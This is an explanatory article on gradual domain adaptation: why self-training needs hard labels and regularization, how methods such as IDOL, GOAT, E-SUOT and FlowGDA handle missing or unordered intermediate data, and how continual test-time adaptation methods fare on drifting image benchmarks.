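A single long step can make self-training fail even if all the other steps are small. If the two clusters on the line jump right by 4, the negative cluster lands where the positive one was. The classifier then labels everything positive, and it keeps doing so however small the later steps are. He and colleagues expect large gaps to matter most when there are few intermediate domains. *Pave Your Own Path* (2025), which adapts classifiers for the nodes of networks, shows a similar jump in simulated data, where the source model classified every source node correctly but assigned every target node of one class to the other.

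A model can sometimes adapt to an abrupt shift, because the distance between domains depends on how the model represents the data. Cai and colleagues adapted a classifier to images from the same categories but new subtypes, much as a model trained only on poodles might have to recognize Labradors as dogs. They started from a network that had learned from unlabeled images to place similar pictures close together. Training on the source alone gave 56.7% accuracy on the target. Adding consistency training raised it to 72.6%, with no intermediate domains.

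Unlabeled data usually show that a jump has happened, but not how the classes moved. If clusters at −2 and 2 are replaced by clusters at 2 and 6, both may have moved by 4, or the cluster at 2 may have stayed put while the one at −2 moved to 6. If the new data barely overlap the old, even labels can't show whether the labeling rule still holds. Oda's detector reports such cases as "incomparable", with a recommendation to collect more data.

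## Why does gradual self-training need hard labels and regularization?

Gradual self-training helps only if retraining changes the classifier. Kumar and colleagues prove that retraining a classifier on its own pseudo-labels, which it already fits, can leave the decision boundary unchanged if the labels are soft, meaning they keep the model's uncertainty, or if no regularization limits the size of the weights.

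### Soft labels

A hard label names one class. A soft label gives a probability for each class, such as 80% female and 20% male. Suppose a network gives a yearbook photo an 80% chance of showing a female student and then trains on the photo with that soft label. If its new prediction is q, the cross-entropy loss is

−0.8 · ln q − 0.2 · ln(1 − q)

The table compares this loss with two alternatives.

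| New prediction q | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with the soft label | 0.526 | 0.500 | 0.545 |
| Loss with the hard label "female" | 0.357 | 0.223 | 0.105 |
| Entropy of the prediction | 0.611 | 0.500 | 0.325 |

The soft-label loss is lowest at 0.8, the old model's prediction. Its slope there is zero, so gradient descent changes nothing. Kumar and colleagues' Example 3.6 extends this to any model and any amount of data. Cross-entropy against a fixed probability is lowest when the prediction equals that probability, and the old model's predictions equal its own soft labels on every example.

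With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as q rises, so training makes the model more confident.

Entropy minimization has the same formula as the soft-label loss, except that the current predictions q and 1 − q replace the fixed labels 0.8 and 0.2. At q = 0.8 the two losses are equal, but entropy falls as q rises and the soft-label loss doesn't, so entropy minimization does move the model.

Training on hard labels differs most from minimizing entropy on uncertain examples. When the model predicts exactly 50%, the slope of the entropy is zero, while the slope of the hard-label loss is steeper than at any other confidence level. Wrong hard labels on uncertain examples can therefore make the model much worse.

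### Scaling up instead of moving

A linear classifier without a limit on its weights can fit hard labels without moving its boundary. If the smallest score magnitude in the unlabeled data is 0.2, multiplying w and b by 5 raises every magnitude to at least 1. The ramp loss on the pseudo-labels is then zero, but every score keeps its sign, so no prediction changes. This is Example 3.5 of Kumar and colleagues. Other classifiers may also reach zero loss, and training could happen to find a better one, but the loss does not favor it.

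Limiting the length of w rules out this solution. The classifier can then raise the scores of nearby examples only by moving or turning its boundary away from them. In the two-point example, this shifted the weight to the coordinate that stayed reliable.

Gradual self-training needs regularization even with unlimited data, because the scaled-up classifier would still fit nearly every pseudo-label. In ordinary supervised learning, regularization matters less as the sample grows, because it mainly prevents a model from fitting the quirks of a small sample.

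### Why the proof caps the loss

Theorem 3.2 uses the ramp loss, which never exceeds 1. The hinge loss is the same function without that cap, so an example far on the wrong side of the boundary can have a loss of 10 or 100. In Example 3.7, Kumar and colleagues show that gradual self-training with the hinge loss can get every target example wrong, even though a single classifier labels every example in all the domains correctly.

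In this version, 10% of the data are outliers and w has length at most 1. Positive examples at (1, 1) make up 45% of the data, and positive outliers at (−1/2, 9) make up 5%. The negative examples are their reflections through the origin. The source classifier has w = (1, 0) and b = 0, so it misclassifies only the outliers. The main positive examples first move to (1/3, 1) and then to (−1/3, 1), the main negative examples move as their reflections, and the outliers stay where they are.

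On the intermediate domain, the source classifier labels the main examples correctly and the outliers wrongly. The table shows the average loss of two classifiers on these pseudo-labels.

| Classifier | Hinge loss | Ramp loss |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the source classifier | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| (0, 1), which is right on every example | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Under the hinge loss, the correct classifier has a loss of 10 on each outlier, so the 10% of wrong labels outweigh the 90% of right ones. Self-training can keep the source classifier, because no classifier within the weight limit has a lower hinge loss. At the next step, the main examples cross the source classifier's boundary, and all its predictions are wrong. Under the ramp loss, every classifier that minimizes the loss has a second weight of at least 0.8 and classifies the whole target correctly.

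The example is rather artificial. Rarer outliers have to be farther away, at a distance of about 99 if they make up 1% of the data. Training on the source labels would also have produced a better starting point, since (0, 1) has no loss on the source data. The example instead assumes a source classifier with a low loss, as the theorem does.

Developers rarely use the ramp loss because it is hard to minimize. It is flat wherever the signed score is below zero, so misclassified examples contribute no gradient. The hinge loss is convex for linear models, so any local minimum is also a global one, and Kumar and colleagues note that it tends to work better for this reason. They train their networks with cross-entropy, which, like the hinge loss, has no upper bound, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover those networks.

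### Removing one ingredient at a time

Neural networks often generalize well without explicit regularization, because the training procedure favors some solutions over others. Kumar and colleagues tested whether this effect is enough for gradual self-training. For the image networks, they removed dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalization, which rescales the network's internal values. The theory uses a different regularizer, a limit on the length of the weights. In a separate run, the researchers kept the regularization but used soft labels.

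| Target accuracy (%) | Gaussians | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard labels and regularization | 99.3 | 83.8 | 82.6 |
| Hard labels, no regularization | 84.6 | 45.8 | 76.5 |
| Soft labels, with regularization | 90.5 | 44.1 | 80.1 |

The first row differs from the main results (87.9% on the digits and 83.8% on Portraits) because Kumar and colleagues trained the source network here without regularization, so that the runs with and without regularization would start from the same model.

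Removing either hard labels or regularization lowers accuracy on the digits by about 40 points. On Portraits, removing regularization lowers accuracy by 6 points. Replacing hard labels with soft ones lowers it by only 2.5 points, and the 90% confidence intervals just overlap (82.6 ± 0.8 with hard labels and 80.1 ± 1.8 with soft labels).

The weakened versions still beat the unadapted source model, which got 31.9% on the digits, so self-training did change the networks somewhat. With soft labels, dropout may be the cause. A network normally predicts with all its units on but trains with some of them off, so its outputs during training don't exactly match its own soft labels, and the loss isn't at its minimum.

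Kumar and colleagues also tested whether more data would make up for missing regularization. They took 2,000, 5,000 or 20,000 images of digits and rotated those same images in 3-degree steps up to 60 degrees.

| Target accuracy (%) | 2,000 images | 5,000 images | 20,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 28.3 | 29.9 | 33.9 |
| Without regularization | 55.7 | 53.6 | 55.1 |
| With regularization | 93.1 | 91.7 | 87.4 |

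The unregularized network did no better with ten times as many images. The gap between it and the regularized network narrowed from 37 points to 32, but only because the regularized network got worse.

### Discarding uncertain examples

When Kumar and colleagues left out the filter that discards the least confident 10% of examples, accuracy fell from 87.9% to 80.3% on rotated digits and from 83.8% to 81.7% on Portraits.

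The filter helps because a small shift creates new errors only near the boundary. As in the proof of Theorem 3.2, a score changes by at most ρR in one step, so an example that crosses the boundary has a score of magnitude at most ρR on the wrong side. Discarding every example with a score that small would remove all the new errors and leave only those the classifier was already making.

But the examples near the boundary also contain the most information about where the boundary should go, so a stricter filter discards useful data. Heidarizadeh and colleagues give the first theoretical justification for percentile cutoffs, such as the lowest 10%, which directly control how much of the data training uses. Their bound has separate terms for accepted errors and rejected inputs, and under mild conditions both accumulate only logarithmically.

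Filtering pseudo-labels by confidence can also backfire. *Improving Self-Training Under Distribution Shifts via Anchored Confidence with Theoretical Guarantees* (2024) attributes many failures of self-training under shift to a growing gap between confidence and accuracy. It proposes combining the model's predictions over time and using the result to smooth noisy pseudo-labels.

In the hinge-loss example, the mislabeled outliers in the intermediate domain have scores of magnitude 1/2, while the correctly labeled main examples have scores of magnitude only 1/3. A filter that dropped the least confident 10% would therefore discard only correct labels and keep all the wrong ones.

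A single cutoff for all classes can also remove much more of one class than of another. Each digit makes up about a tenth of MNIST, so in the worst case a filter that discards 10% of the images could remove every image of one digit, and the next network would have no examples of it.

### Changing the training rule

Later methods keep hard labels but change how each round of training works. The table shows the papers' reported target accuracy for plain gradual self-training and each modified method.

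| Change | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training in every domain | 90.1 → 90.6 | 82.0 → 84.8 |
| Adversarial training, tuned | 90.1 → 97.2 | 82.0 → 86.0 |
| Sharpness-aware minimization | 93.8 → 94.5 | 93.3 → 94.2 |
| Dynamic weighting | 83.8 → 97.6 | 82.6 → 87.1 |

#### Adversarial self-training

Adversarial training alters each training example slightly, in whatever way raises the loss most, and trains on the altered version. Shi and Liu (2023), in *Adversarial Self-Training Improves Robustness and Generalization for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, applied it to pseudo-labeled data to protect models against deliberately altered inputs. On rotated digits, accuracy on such inputs rose from 6% to 84%. Accuracy on ordinary inputs also rose, which surprised them because adversarial training often lowers it.

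Shi and Liu attribute the benefit of adversarial training to its tolerance of wrong labels. They compared pairs of runs that were identical up to a given domain, where one run switched to adversarial training and the other didn't. The adversarial run was more accurate on that domain except in the first two cases, where nearly all the labels were correct.

They also prove the effect in a simple case with two bell-shaped classes on a line, centered at −μ and μ. The best threshold is 0, but the classifier from the previous domain has its threshold at 0.3. Ordinary training that minimizes the error rate on the pseudo-labels returns 0.3 again, since that threshold fits all of them. Adversarial training with alterations of up to 0.1 also counts an example as an error if it lies within 0.1 of the threshold. Moving the threshold to where the data are sparser reduces these errors, so adversarial training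 shifts it to 0.2. This enforces a margin, as the limit on the weights does in the theory of Kumar and colleagues.

The larger gains in the table depend on tuning. Shi and Liu used plain self-training for the first few domains and chose when to switch to adversarial self-training using a validation set from the target domain. A developer without target labels couldn't do this. They also found that adversarial self-training works better with a weaker filter, which discards 5% of examples instead of 10%, whereas plain self-training gets worse as the filter gets weaker, which fits their explanation.

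#### Sharpness-aware minimization

Sharpness-aware minimization alters the weights instead of the inputs. At each update, it finds a small change to the weights that raises the loss, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and applies that gradient to the original ones. Schapiro and Zhao report an average gain of 0.82 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. They also list a learning rate ten times higher for this method than for the baseline, which may account for some of the gain.

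One of their variants, K-SAM, computes its updates only from the examples with the highest loss. It beat the baseline on all four data sets when the network trained only on the source's true labels. In gradual self-training it did worse than the baseline on three of the four, with 85% accuracy on rotated digits compared with the baseline's 94%. This is probably because the pseudo-labeled examples with the highest loss are often the ones with wrong labels.

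#### Dynamic weighting between neighboring domains

*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* smooths the move from one domain to the next. Each update combines a batch from the old domain, weighted 1 − ϱ, with a batch from the new one, weighted ϱ. During training, ϱ rises from 0 to 1 in equal steps. The model also labels each batch just before training on it, instead of labeling the whole domain at once. The paper attributes the gains to the gradual weighting and argues that labeling in batches limits error accumulation.

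The 14-point gain on rotated digits is doubtful because the baseline figures of 83.8% and 82.6% are identical to those in Kumar and colleagues' ablation, where the digits were rotated by up to 60 degrees, while the new method's digits were rotated by only 45. The paper's results also suggest that the weighting adds little. Accuracy on the digits was 96.9% with six domains and no intermediate weighting steps, and the best result was 97.6%.

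A separate test, using only the source and target domains, compared schedules for ϱ. On the digits, raising ϱ in four equal steps gave 88.1%, and holding it at 0.5 gave 84.1%. But another table in the paper reports 83.6% for what appears to be the same equal-step setup, a discrepancy larger than the difference between the schedules. On Portraits, equal steps beat the fixed weight by only 0.6 points.

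## What can be done when intermediate data are missing, sparse or out of order?

Gradual self-training needs unlabeled data from between the source and the target, in the right order and without large gaps. Yearbook photos come with dates, but many collections don't, and some contain few or no examples from the period in between. Researchers have proposed methods for each of these situations, all of which replace the missing information with an assumption about how the data changed between source and target.

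### Sorting unordered data

Chen and Chao (2021), in *Gradual Domain Adaptation without Indexed Intermediate Domains*, start from a single unsorted set of unlabeled intermediate examples. Their method, IDOL, first gives each example a rough position between source and target, then refines the order.

IDOL estimates each example's rough position by training a network to tell source inputs from target inputs, which requires no class labels. The network's scores are unreliable for examples that resemble neither end, so IDOL works inward from both ends. In each round, it adds the examples that look most like the source to the source side and those that look most like the target to the target side, then retrains the network on the enlarged sides. The side an example joined and the round in which it joined determine its position.

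IDOL refines the domains using the classifier. Suppose the classifier has already adapted to domain 5. IDOL self-trains it on a candidate for domain 6, then self-trains it back on domain 5, and compares the new predictions there with the old ones. If the candidate preserves the distinction between the classes, the two sets of predictions should agree, which Chen and Chao call cycle consistency. There are too many possible subsets of examples to try them all, so IDOL gives each remaining example a weight, adjusts the weights to improve the agreement, and picks the examples with the highest weights.

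The table shows target accuracy after gradual self-training on differently ordered data, in percent.

| Order of the intermediate data | Rotated MNIST | Portraits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 39.5 | 81.1 |
| By the classifier's confidence | 45.5 | 79.3 |
| IDOL, rough positions only | 85.7 | 83.4 |
| IDOL with refinement | 87.5 | 85.5 |
| True angle or year | 87.9 | 83.8 |
| True angle or year, with refinement | 93.3 | 85.8 |

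IDOL recovers nearly all the benefit of the true order on the digits. Ordering by confidence does badly because it selects easy examples, which aren't necessarily the ones closest to the current domain. Order matters much less on Portraits, where even random batches come within 3 points of the true order.

The recorded order isn't always the best. People write digits at a slant, so an image labeled 0 degrees may already be tilted. Two students photographed in the same year can have hairstyles from different decades. IDOL's sequence for Portraits has a correlation of 0.73 with the years, and Chen and Chao suggest that this sequence follows a smoother change in fashions.

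Cycle consistency would detect the failure of direct adaptation in the two-point example. Any classifier that fits the swapped target labels gets both source points wrong, so adapting back to the source reproduces none of the original labels. But the check would miss the failure caused by the jump of 4 in the example of clusters on a line. The source classifier labels every target point positive there, and self-training can leave the boundary at 0. Adapting back then reproduces all the original labels, so the check passes even though half of the target labels are wrong.

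Real data pools also contain irrelevant examples. When Chen and Chao widened the range of intermediate digit rotations to −30 to 90 degrees, beyond both source and target, accuracy fell to 77.0%, and refinement raised it to 81.3%. In a harder test, they adapted a classifier between two collections of object photos, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, using unlabeled images that included unknown classes. The source model reached 76.6%, pooled self-training 61.1% and IDOL 78.1%, so IDOL gained only 1.5 points but avoided the large loss from pooling.

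### Filling the gaps between sparse domains

Intermediate data can be sparse because there are too few examples or because the domains are too far apart. When Chen and Chao kept only 30% of the intermediate examples, in the correct order, accuracy fell by 14 points on the digits and 5 on Portraits. When they instead merged the digits into domains twice as large, which makes each step longer, accuracy on the digits fell by 11 points.

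A developer who can collect only one intermediate batch should probably take it from the middle of the shift. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* tested this on digits rotated from 0 to 60 degrees, with a single intermediate domain. Accuracy was highest and most stable when that domain was near 30 degrees, and lowest with no intermediate domain.

He and colleagues generate additional domains between the real ones. Their method, GOAT, uses optimal transport, the cheapest plan for moving one set of points onto another, whose cost is the Wasserstein distance. For two neighboring domains with equally many examples, GOAT works as follows:

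1. Pass all the examples through the first two layers of the source-trained network, which turns each image into a list of numbers, its features.
2. Match every example in the left domain with one in the right domain so that the total distance between partners is as small as possible.
3. Move each left example in a straight line toward its partner. To generate three domains, stop a quarter, half and three quarters of the way.
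4. Self-train the remaining layers on each generated domain in turn, then on the right domain.
5. Repeat for the next pair of neighbors.

The straight lines keep the path as short as possible, which He and colleagues recommend based on their additive bound. The matching takes the most computation. Solving it exactly takes time that grows slightly faster than the cube of the number of examples, so for large data sets they offer an approximate version whose time grows roughly with the square.

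GOAT interpolates features rather than pixels because averaging the pixels of an upright 7 and a tilted 7 gives an image of both digits superimposed, not a 7 at an intermediate angle. In tests with two real intermediate domains, interpolating features from the second layer worked much better than interpolating pixels, and also better than interpolating features from deeper layers.

How examples are matched across domains also matters. Random pairs gave hardly any gain over plain gradual self-training, while optimal transport did nearly as well as the true pairing of each digit with its own rotated copy. This test is easier than most real problems because the target images are rotated source images, so every example has an exact match.

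He and colleagues ran gradual self-training with and without generated domains. The table gives the target accuracy in percent.

| Intermediate domains | Rotated MNIST (45°) | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 40.5 | 73.3 | 63.0 |
| Four generated | 47.5 | 79.1 | 74.2 | 66.5 |
| Four real | 75.5 | 77.4 | 82.0 | 67.7 |
| Four real, with generated ones in each gap | 86.4 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 69.7 |

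The last row shows the best of four settings. Filling the gaps between real domains improved results by 11 points on the rotated digits and 14 on the color-shifted ones, but the gains of about 2 points on Portraits and Cover Type are within the noise.

### When the pairs are wrong

GOAT solves the two-point example without intermediate data. The optimal transport matching pairs each source point with the target point of its own class, and the halfway point for the positive class is (1, 1/3), which matches the real intermediate domain exactly. But the same unlabeled data could come from the second world, where (1, −1/3) is a negative example. GOAT would generate the same points there and get every target label wrong. Generated domains contain no information beyond the data they come from, so we can't use them to tell which world is real.

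He and colleagues explicitly assume a feature space in which the same features have the same label probabilities in every domain. Even when that holds, the matching with the smallest total distance between paired examples can pair examples from different classes.

In the earlier example of two discs at (−2, 0) and (2, 0) that rotate about the origin, gradual self-training followed the discs without error when the real domains were 10 degrees apart. Suppose the developer has only the source and the data after a rotation of 120 degrees. The positive disc is now at about (−1, 1.7), which is 3.5 from where it started, while the negative disc is at (1, −1.7), only 2 from the positive disc's starting point. The matching with the smallest total distance therefore pairs each class with the other one. The generated discs move smoothly to the wrong places and stay well apart, so self-training fits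 every generated domain perfectly but ends with an error of 100% on the target data.

A change in class proportions causes a different problem. If two clusters stay where they are but the positive share rises from 50% to 70%, the matching has to move a fifth of all points from the negative cluster to the positive one. Halfway through, those points lie in the gap between the clusters, where the decision boundary should be. The generated domain therefore lacks the low-density region that self-training depends on, although both real domains have it. Class proportions also change somewhat in the Portraits dataset.

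### No intermediate data at all

GIFT, the method in *Gradual Domain Adaptation in the Wild*, creates virtual examples by mixing the features of a source example with those of a target example. The mixture starts as almost all source and ends as almost all target. To avoid mixing different classes, GIFT pairs each source example with a target example that the current model gives the same label, which worked better than random pairing. But the matching relies on target pseudo-labels, which are least reliable when the shift is large. In the two-point example, the source classifier swaps the target labels, so GIFT would pair each class with the other.

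On the two crescents rotated by 90 degrees, GIFT gained about 20 points, half the gain from self-training through the real intermediate steps. It added little to repeated self-training on natural shifts but more on artificially altered photos.

Other methods learn a flow, a rule that moves source examples step by step until they resemble the target. Many first estimate the target's probability density, which is difficult to do from samples alone. E-SUOT, the method in *Rethinking the Flow-Based Gradual Domain Adaptation*, avoids this estimate. At each step it looks for the distribution ρ that minimizes

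W₂²(ρ, current domain)/(2η) + D(ρ, target)

W₂ is the 2-Wasserstein distance, which averages squared distances, and D measures how much ρ differs from the target. The first term keeps the step short, and a smaller η makes it shorter. A neural network learns how to move the source examples, and the classifier trains on the moved examples at every stage.

E-SUOT doesn't depend on pseudo-labels because each source example keeps its label as the flow moves it. This assumes that the label stays correct wherever the example ends up. The flow uses no class information, which the paper lists as a limitation. If the flow moves a positive example into the negative cluster, the classifier trains on a wrong label with no sign of the error.

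The paper compares E-SUOT with gradual self-training, GOAT and others. All the methods used features already compressed with UMAP, a dimensionality reduction algorithm. The table shows some of the target accuracies in percent.

| | Portraits | Digits, 45° | Digits, 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 71.2 | 58.4 | 36.8 |
| Self-training | 77.4 | 58.7 | 39.9 |
| Gradual self-training, four intermediate domains | 76.1 | 59.2 | 39.9 |
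| GOAT | 74.9 | 65.0 | 37.2 |
| E-SUOT | 86.4 | 72.1 | 51.0 |

E-SUOT clearly outperforms gradual self-training here, but the version it was compared with is weak. Four intermediate domains barely helped that baseline, while four real ones added 25 points at the same 45 degrees in He and colleagues' experiments. The compressed features are probably the reason, since they prevent the network from relearning how to process rotated images. At 60 degrees, Kumar and colleagues' network reached 87.9% with real intermediate images, compared with 51.0% for E-SUOT.

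E-SUOT's result also depends on the choice of divergence D. With the standard choice, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, accuracy on the 45-degree digits was 72.1%. Three alternatives gave about 60%, roughly the same as gradual self-training. A developer without target labels would have no reliable way to choose among these divergences.

Generated domains have not convincingly beaten real ones. He and colleagues compared the two directly and found that four generated domains were far behind four real ones on rotated digits and Portraits, and slightly behind on Cover Type. The generated domains were ahead only on Color-Shift MNIST, by 79.1% to 77.4%, which is well within the noise. That shift adds the same amount to every pixel, so the data do move in a straight line. The strongest evidence for generated domains is E-SUOT's 86.4% on Portraits, which is higher than the 83.8% that Kumar and colleagues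 got with 14,000 real intermediate photos. But the two experiments used different features, and the starting accuracies of their source models differed by 4 points.

Generating intermediate domains is harder for graphs, such as networks of papers linked by citations, than for images. Two images have the same grid of pixels, but the nodes of two graphs don't correspond in any obvious way, and the links have to change along with the features. *Gradual Domain Adaptation for Graph Learning* (2025) extends gradual adaptation to graphs. It also describes TTL, a method that chooses intermediate domains from candidates by how difficult each one is and how close they are to one another. TTL may be safer than interpolation for a developer who has several related data sets.

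### Learning the movement from real domains

FlowGDA also learns a flow, by training a network to predict the straight-line movement from an example in one domain to an example in the next. *Learning Domain Trajectories with Flow Matching for Gradual Domain Adaptation* states that the method relies on real intermediate domains in a meaningful order, so it doesn't solve the problem of missing data.

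As described, FlowGDA's training pairs examples by their position in the batch, with no mention of matching by class, so many pairs presumably join different classes. The network also receives the destination example as an input, so it could calculate the movement directly without learning how the whole domain moves. As a safeguard, FlowGDA uses a loss that keeps the original classifier accurate on moved source examples. Removing that loss lowered accuracy by 1.6 to 2.8 points on the four data sets. The safeguard assumes that each class still looks much the same along the path.

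*SWAT* applies adversarial training to real sequences of domains. One network learns to tell the features of neighboring domains apart, while the feature extractor learns to make them indistinguishable. The pair of domains being compared moves gradually from the source toward the target. Features can match overall even when a class in one domain is aligned with a different class in the next, but short steps make that less likely.

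The FlowGDA paper reports the following target accuracies in percent.

| | Rotated MNIST | Color-Shift MNIST | Portraits | Cover Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual self-training | 83.8 | 74.0 | 82.6 | 73.5 |
| GOAT | 86.4 | 91.8 | 83.6 | 69.9 |
| Adversarial self-training | 90.6 | not given | 84.8 | not given |
| FlowGDA | 97.0 | 99.2 | 87.6 | 76.1 |

The gradual self-training scores for rotated MNIST and Portraits again come from Kumar and colleagues' ablation run. Their main results are higher, at 87.9% on rotated MNIST and 83.8% on Portraits. Compared with those, FlowGDA's lead shrinks from 13 points to 9 on rotated MNIST and from 5 to 4 on Portraits.

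GOAT's scores match those from the best settings of He and colleagues, who rotated the digits by 45 degrees instead of 60. On Cover Type, GOAT's 69.9% is lower than the table's score for plain gradual self-training, but the two numbers come from different experiments, so the table doesn't show that GOAT reduces accuracy. In He and colleagues' experiments, GOAT got 69.9% with three real domains and two generated ones in each gap, while gradual self-training got 66.9% with the same three real domains.

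The table also leaves out the dynamic weighting method, which several of the same researchers developed. FlowGDA scores slightly below that method's reported result on rotated digits and half a point above it on Portraits.

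## Does gradual drift make continual test-time adaptation safe?

Gradual drift does not make continual test-time adaptation safe. This approach updates a deployed model on its own unlabeled inputs, which arrive as the world changes and so provide real intermediate data in the right order. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) tested 14 adaptation methods on long streams of photos whose corruption changes smoothly. Eight of them did worse than the unadapted source model on at least one of three difficulty levels.

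### What changes when a live model adapts

*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual rules. The model sees each batch once, normally makes one small update per batch, gets no signal when the distribution changes, and has no access to the source data. For example, a self-driving car trained on clear days must adapt to snow, fog and darkness as they come. Most of these rules break an assumption behind the gradual self-training theorems.

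The batches in these experiments are small, often 64 examples. In the setting of the two-point example, the sampling term in Theorem 3.2 is 0.19 for 2,000 examples but 1.05 for 64. The loss can't exceed 1, so the theorem gives no guarantee at that batch size, even if the previous classifier was perfect.

The model also doesn't train to convergence. The theorem relies on the model fully fitting the pseudo-labels to restore the margin before the next step. A single gradient update may restore only part of it, so steady drift can shrink the margin faster than the updates restore it.

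Without domain boundaries, the simplest choice is to treat every batch as a new domain. Each step is then tiny, but there are many more rounds. The bound on the loss at least doubles per round, so with a source loss of 1% it passes 100% within seven rounds. A stream of 75,000 images in batches of 64 has about 1,170 rounds. A batch can also mix old and new conditions, and then some examples move a long way in one step.

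The theorem also requires constant class proportions, but a batch of 64 photos can't include all 1,000 classes of a large image data set, and neighboring video frames show mostly the same objects.

Lacking the source data doesn't violate the assumptions of gradual self-training, which uses the human labels only to train its first classifier. But a developer without those labels loses a safeguard used by methods such as FlowGDA, which keep training on the labels along the whole path.

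### How an adapting model collapses

Many methods build on Tent, published in 2021. For each batch, Tent recalculates the statistics that the network's batch normalization layers use to rescale their inputs. It then takes one gradient step to lower the entropy of the predictions, changing only those layers' scale and shift parameters.

Han, Na and Hwang (2025) warn in *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* that a model that assigns the same class to every image with complete confidence has zero entropy, the lowest possible value. The gradient there is also zero, so training does not correct the model. Hard pseudo-labels have the same problem, because such a model agrees perfectly with its own labels.

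Their experiments include online pseudo-labeling on ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, to photos from 1,000 classes. The corruptions came one after another at the highest of five severity levels, with abrupt switches. On the first nine, pseudo-labeling beat the unadapted model every time, by 8 to 25 points, so a check at that stage would have suggested that the adaptation was working well. On the tenth, fog, its accuracy fell to 6%, and on the last five it stayed below 2%. Over the whole stream it averaged 39%, compared with 44% for the unadapted model.

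### Abrupt and gradual corruption compared

*Introducing Intermediate Domains for Effective Self-Training during Test-Time* (Marsden, Döbler and Yang, 2022) tests the same methods on abrupt and gradual versions of ImageNet-C, CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C. The two CIFAR benchmarks apply the same corruptions as ImageNet-C to small images from 10 and 100 classes. In the abrupt version, each corruption appears only at severity 5. In the gradual version, the severity climbs from 1 to 5 and falls back to 1 before the next corruption starts, so the switch happens when both corruptions are mild.

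Two of the methods they tested were new at the time. CoTTA (2022) keeps two copies of the network, a student that trains on every batch and a teacher that supplies the labels. The teacher's weights are a slowly changing moving average of the student's. At each update, CoTTA resets a few randomly chosen student weights to their source values. AdaContrast (2022) combines pseudo-labels with a contrastive loss, which trains the network to produce similar features for two altered versions of the same image.

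The table shows percent accuracy at severity 5, first for the abrupt version and then for the gradual one. The first two rows don't depend on the order of the data.

| | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 56.5 | 53.6 | 18.0 |
| Recalculated normalization only | 79.6 | 64.6 | 31.4 |
| Tent | 79.3 → 74.9 | 39.1 → 24.1 | 37.4 → 41.1 |
| AdaContrast | 81.5 → 84.2 | 66.6 → 64.1 | 34.5 → 27.4 |
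| CoTTA | 83.8 → 85.8 | 67.5 → 71.7 | 37.3 → 56.9 |
| GTTA (mixup, one update) | 82.8 → 85.0 | 69.6 → 72.4 | 39.7 → 48.2 |

Gradual change helped CoTTA and GTTA (Marsden et al.) on all three benchmarks, but it made Tent worse on two of them. On CIFAR-100-C, Tent ended up 40 points below a model that only recalculated its normalization statistics.

Marsden and colleagues attribute Tent's decline to the length of the gradual stream, which has nine segments per corruption instead of one. The extra length may also have inflated the gains. CoTTA improved by 20 points on ImageNet-C when the steps were small, but it also trained on nine times as many images, with the same photos repeated at each severity. Sójka, Masana and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, ran the abrupt version of ImageNet-C once and then 20 times in a row. CoTTA's average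 accuracy rose from 36.8% to 52.8% without any gradual change.

#### Making the steps smaller

GTTA makes each shift smaller by creating intermediate domains as the data arrive, which requires the source data. For each batch, it first alters labeled source images to look more like the current inputs and trains on them with their true labels. It then self-trains on the current inputs, using only pseudo-labels whose confidence is above a threshold that adjusts over time.

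The first stage has two versions. The mixup version blends pixels, with a weight of two thirds on a source image and one third on the test image with the most similar predicted class probabilities. The style transfer version passes the source image through a separate network, gives its internal features the same averages and spreads as those of a test image, and turns the result back into a picture. Mixup suits corruptions that add something to the image, such as noise or snow. On ImageNet-R, a set of drawings and other renditions of ImageNet classes, style transfer reached 46.2% accuracy, compared with 43.6% for mixup and 42.6% for CoTTA.

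Marsden and colleagues also built CarlaTTA, a set of simulated drives in which light and weather change smoothly. The model labels each pixel as road, car, building and so on. The score is the average overlap between the predicted and true regions, in percent.

| | Day to night | Repeated light and weather cycles | City to highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 58.4 | 46.6 | 28.7 |
| Recalculated normalization only | 62.0 | 52.6 | 32.8 |
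| Tent | 61.5 | 50.3 | 32.0 |
| CoTTA | 61.4 | 46.4 | 33.8 |
| Self-training without style transfer | 63.2 | 50.3 | 33.2 |
| Style transfer without self-training | 66.0 | 59.1 | 41.9 |
| GTTA with style transfer | 66.7 | 60.3 | 44.8 |

The drift here is gradual, but on the longest drive (middle column), every method that learned only from its own predictions did worse than recalculating the normalization statistics. Most of GTTA's gain comes from style transfer, which uses true labels. Self-training added only 0.7 to 2.9 points on these three drives, and it lowered the score by 0.6 points on a fourth, from clear weather to fog.

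### Millions of smoothly changing images

Press and colleagues introduced Continually Changing Corruptions (CCC) in 2023 to test adaptation over much longer streams. In CCC, one corruption fades while the next one grows, so the images change gradually, as in the rotating digits. CCC has three difficulty levels, each with three orderings of the corruptions and three speeds of change. Sójka and colleagues used a medium stream of 7.5 million images, which takes about 117,000 updates at 64 images per batch.

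Researchers also use "gradual" for benchmarks that change in another way. Maharana and colleagues describe one in which the mix of images shifts from the old domain to the new one. Gradual self-training failed on a sequence of this kind with rotated digits. CCC avoids that problem, so it is a fairer test of whether small steps protect a model.

Lim and colleagues ran the 14 methods with ResNet-50, a standard image network. The table shows some of the accuracies, in percent.

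| | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 |
| RoTTA | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 17.5 | 9.8 | 1.5 |
| EATA | 49.5 | 39.2 | 0.8 |
| SAR | 37.9 | 22.3 | 2.0 |
| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 |

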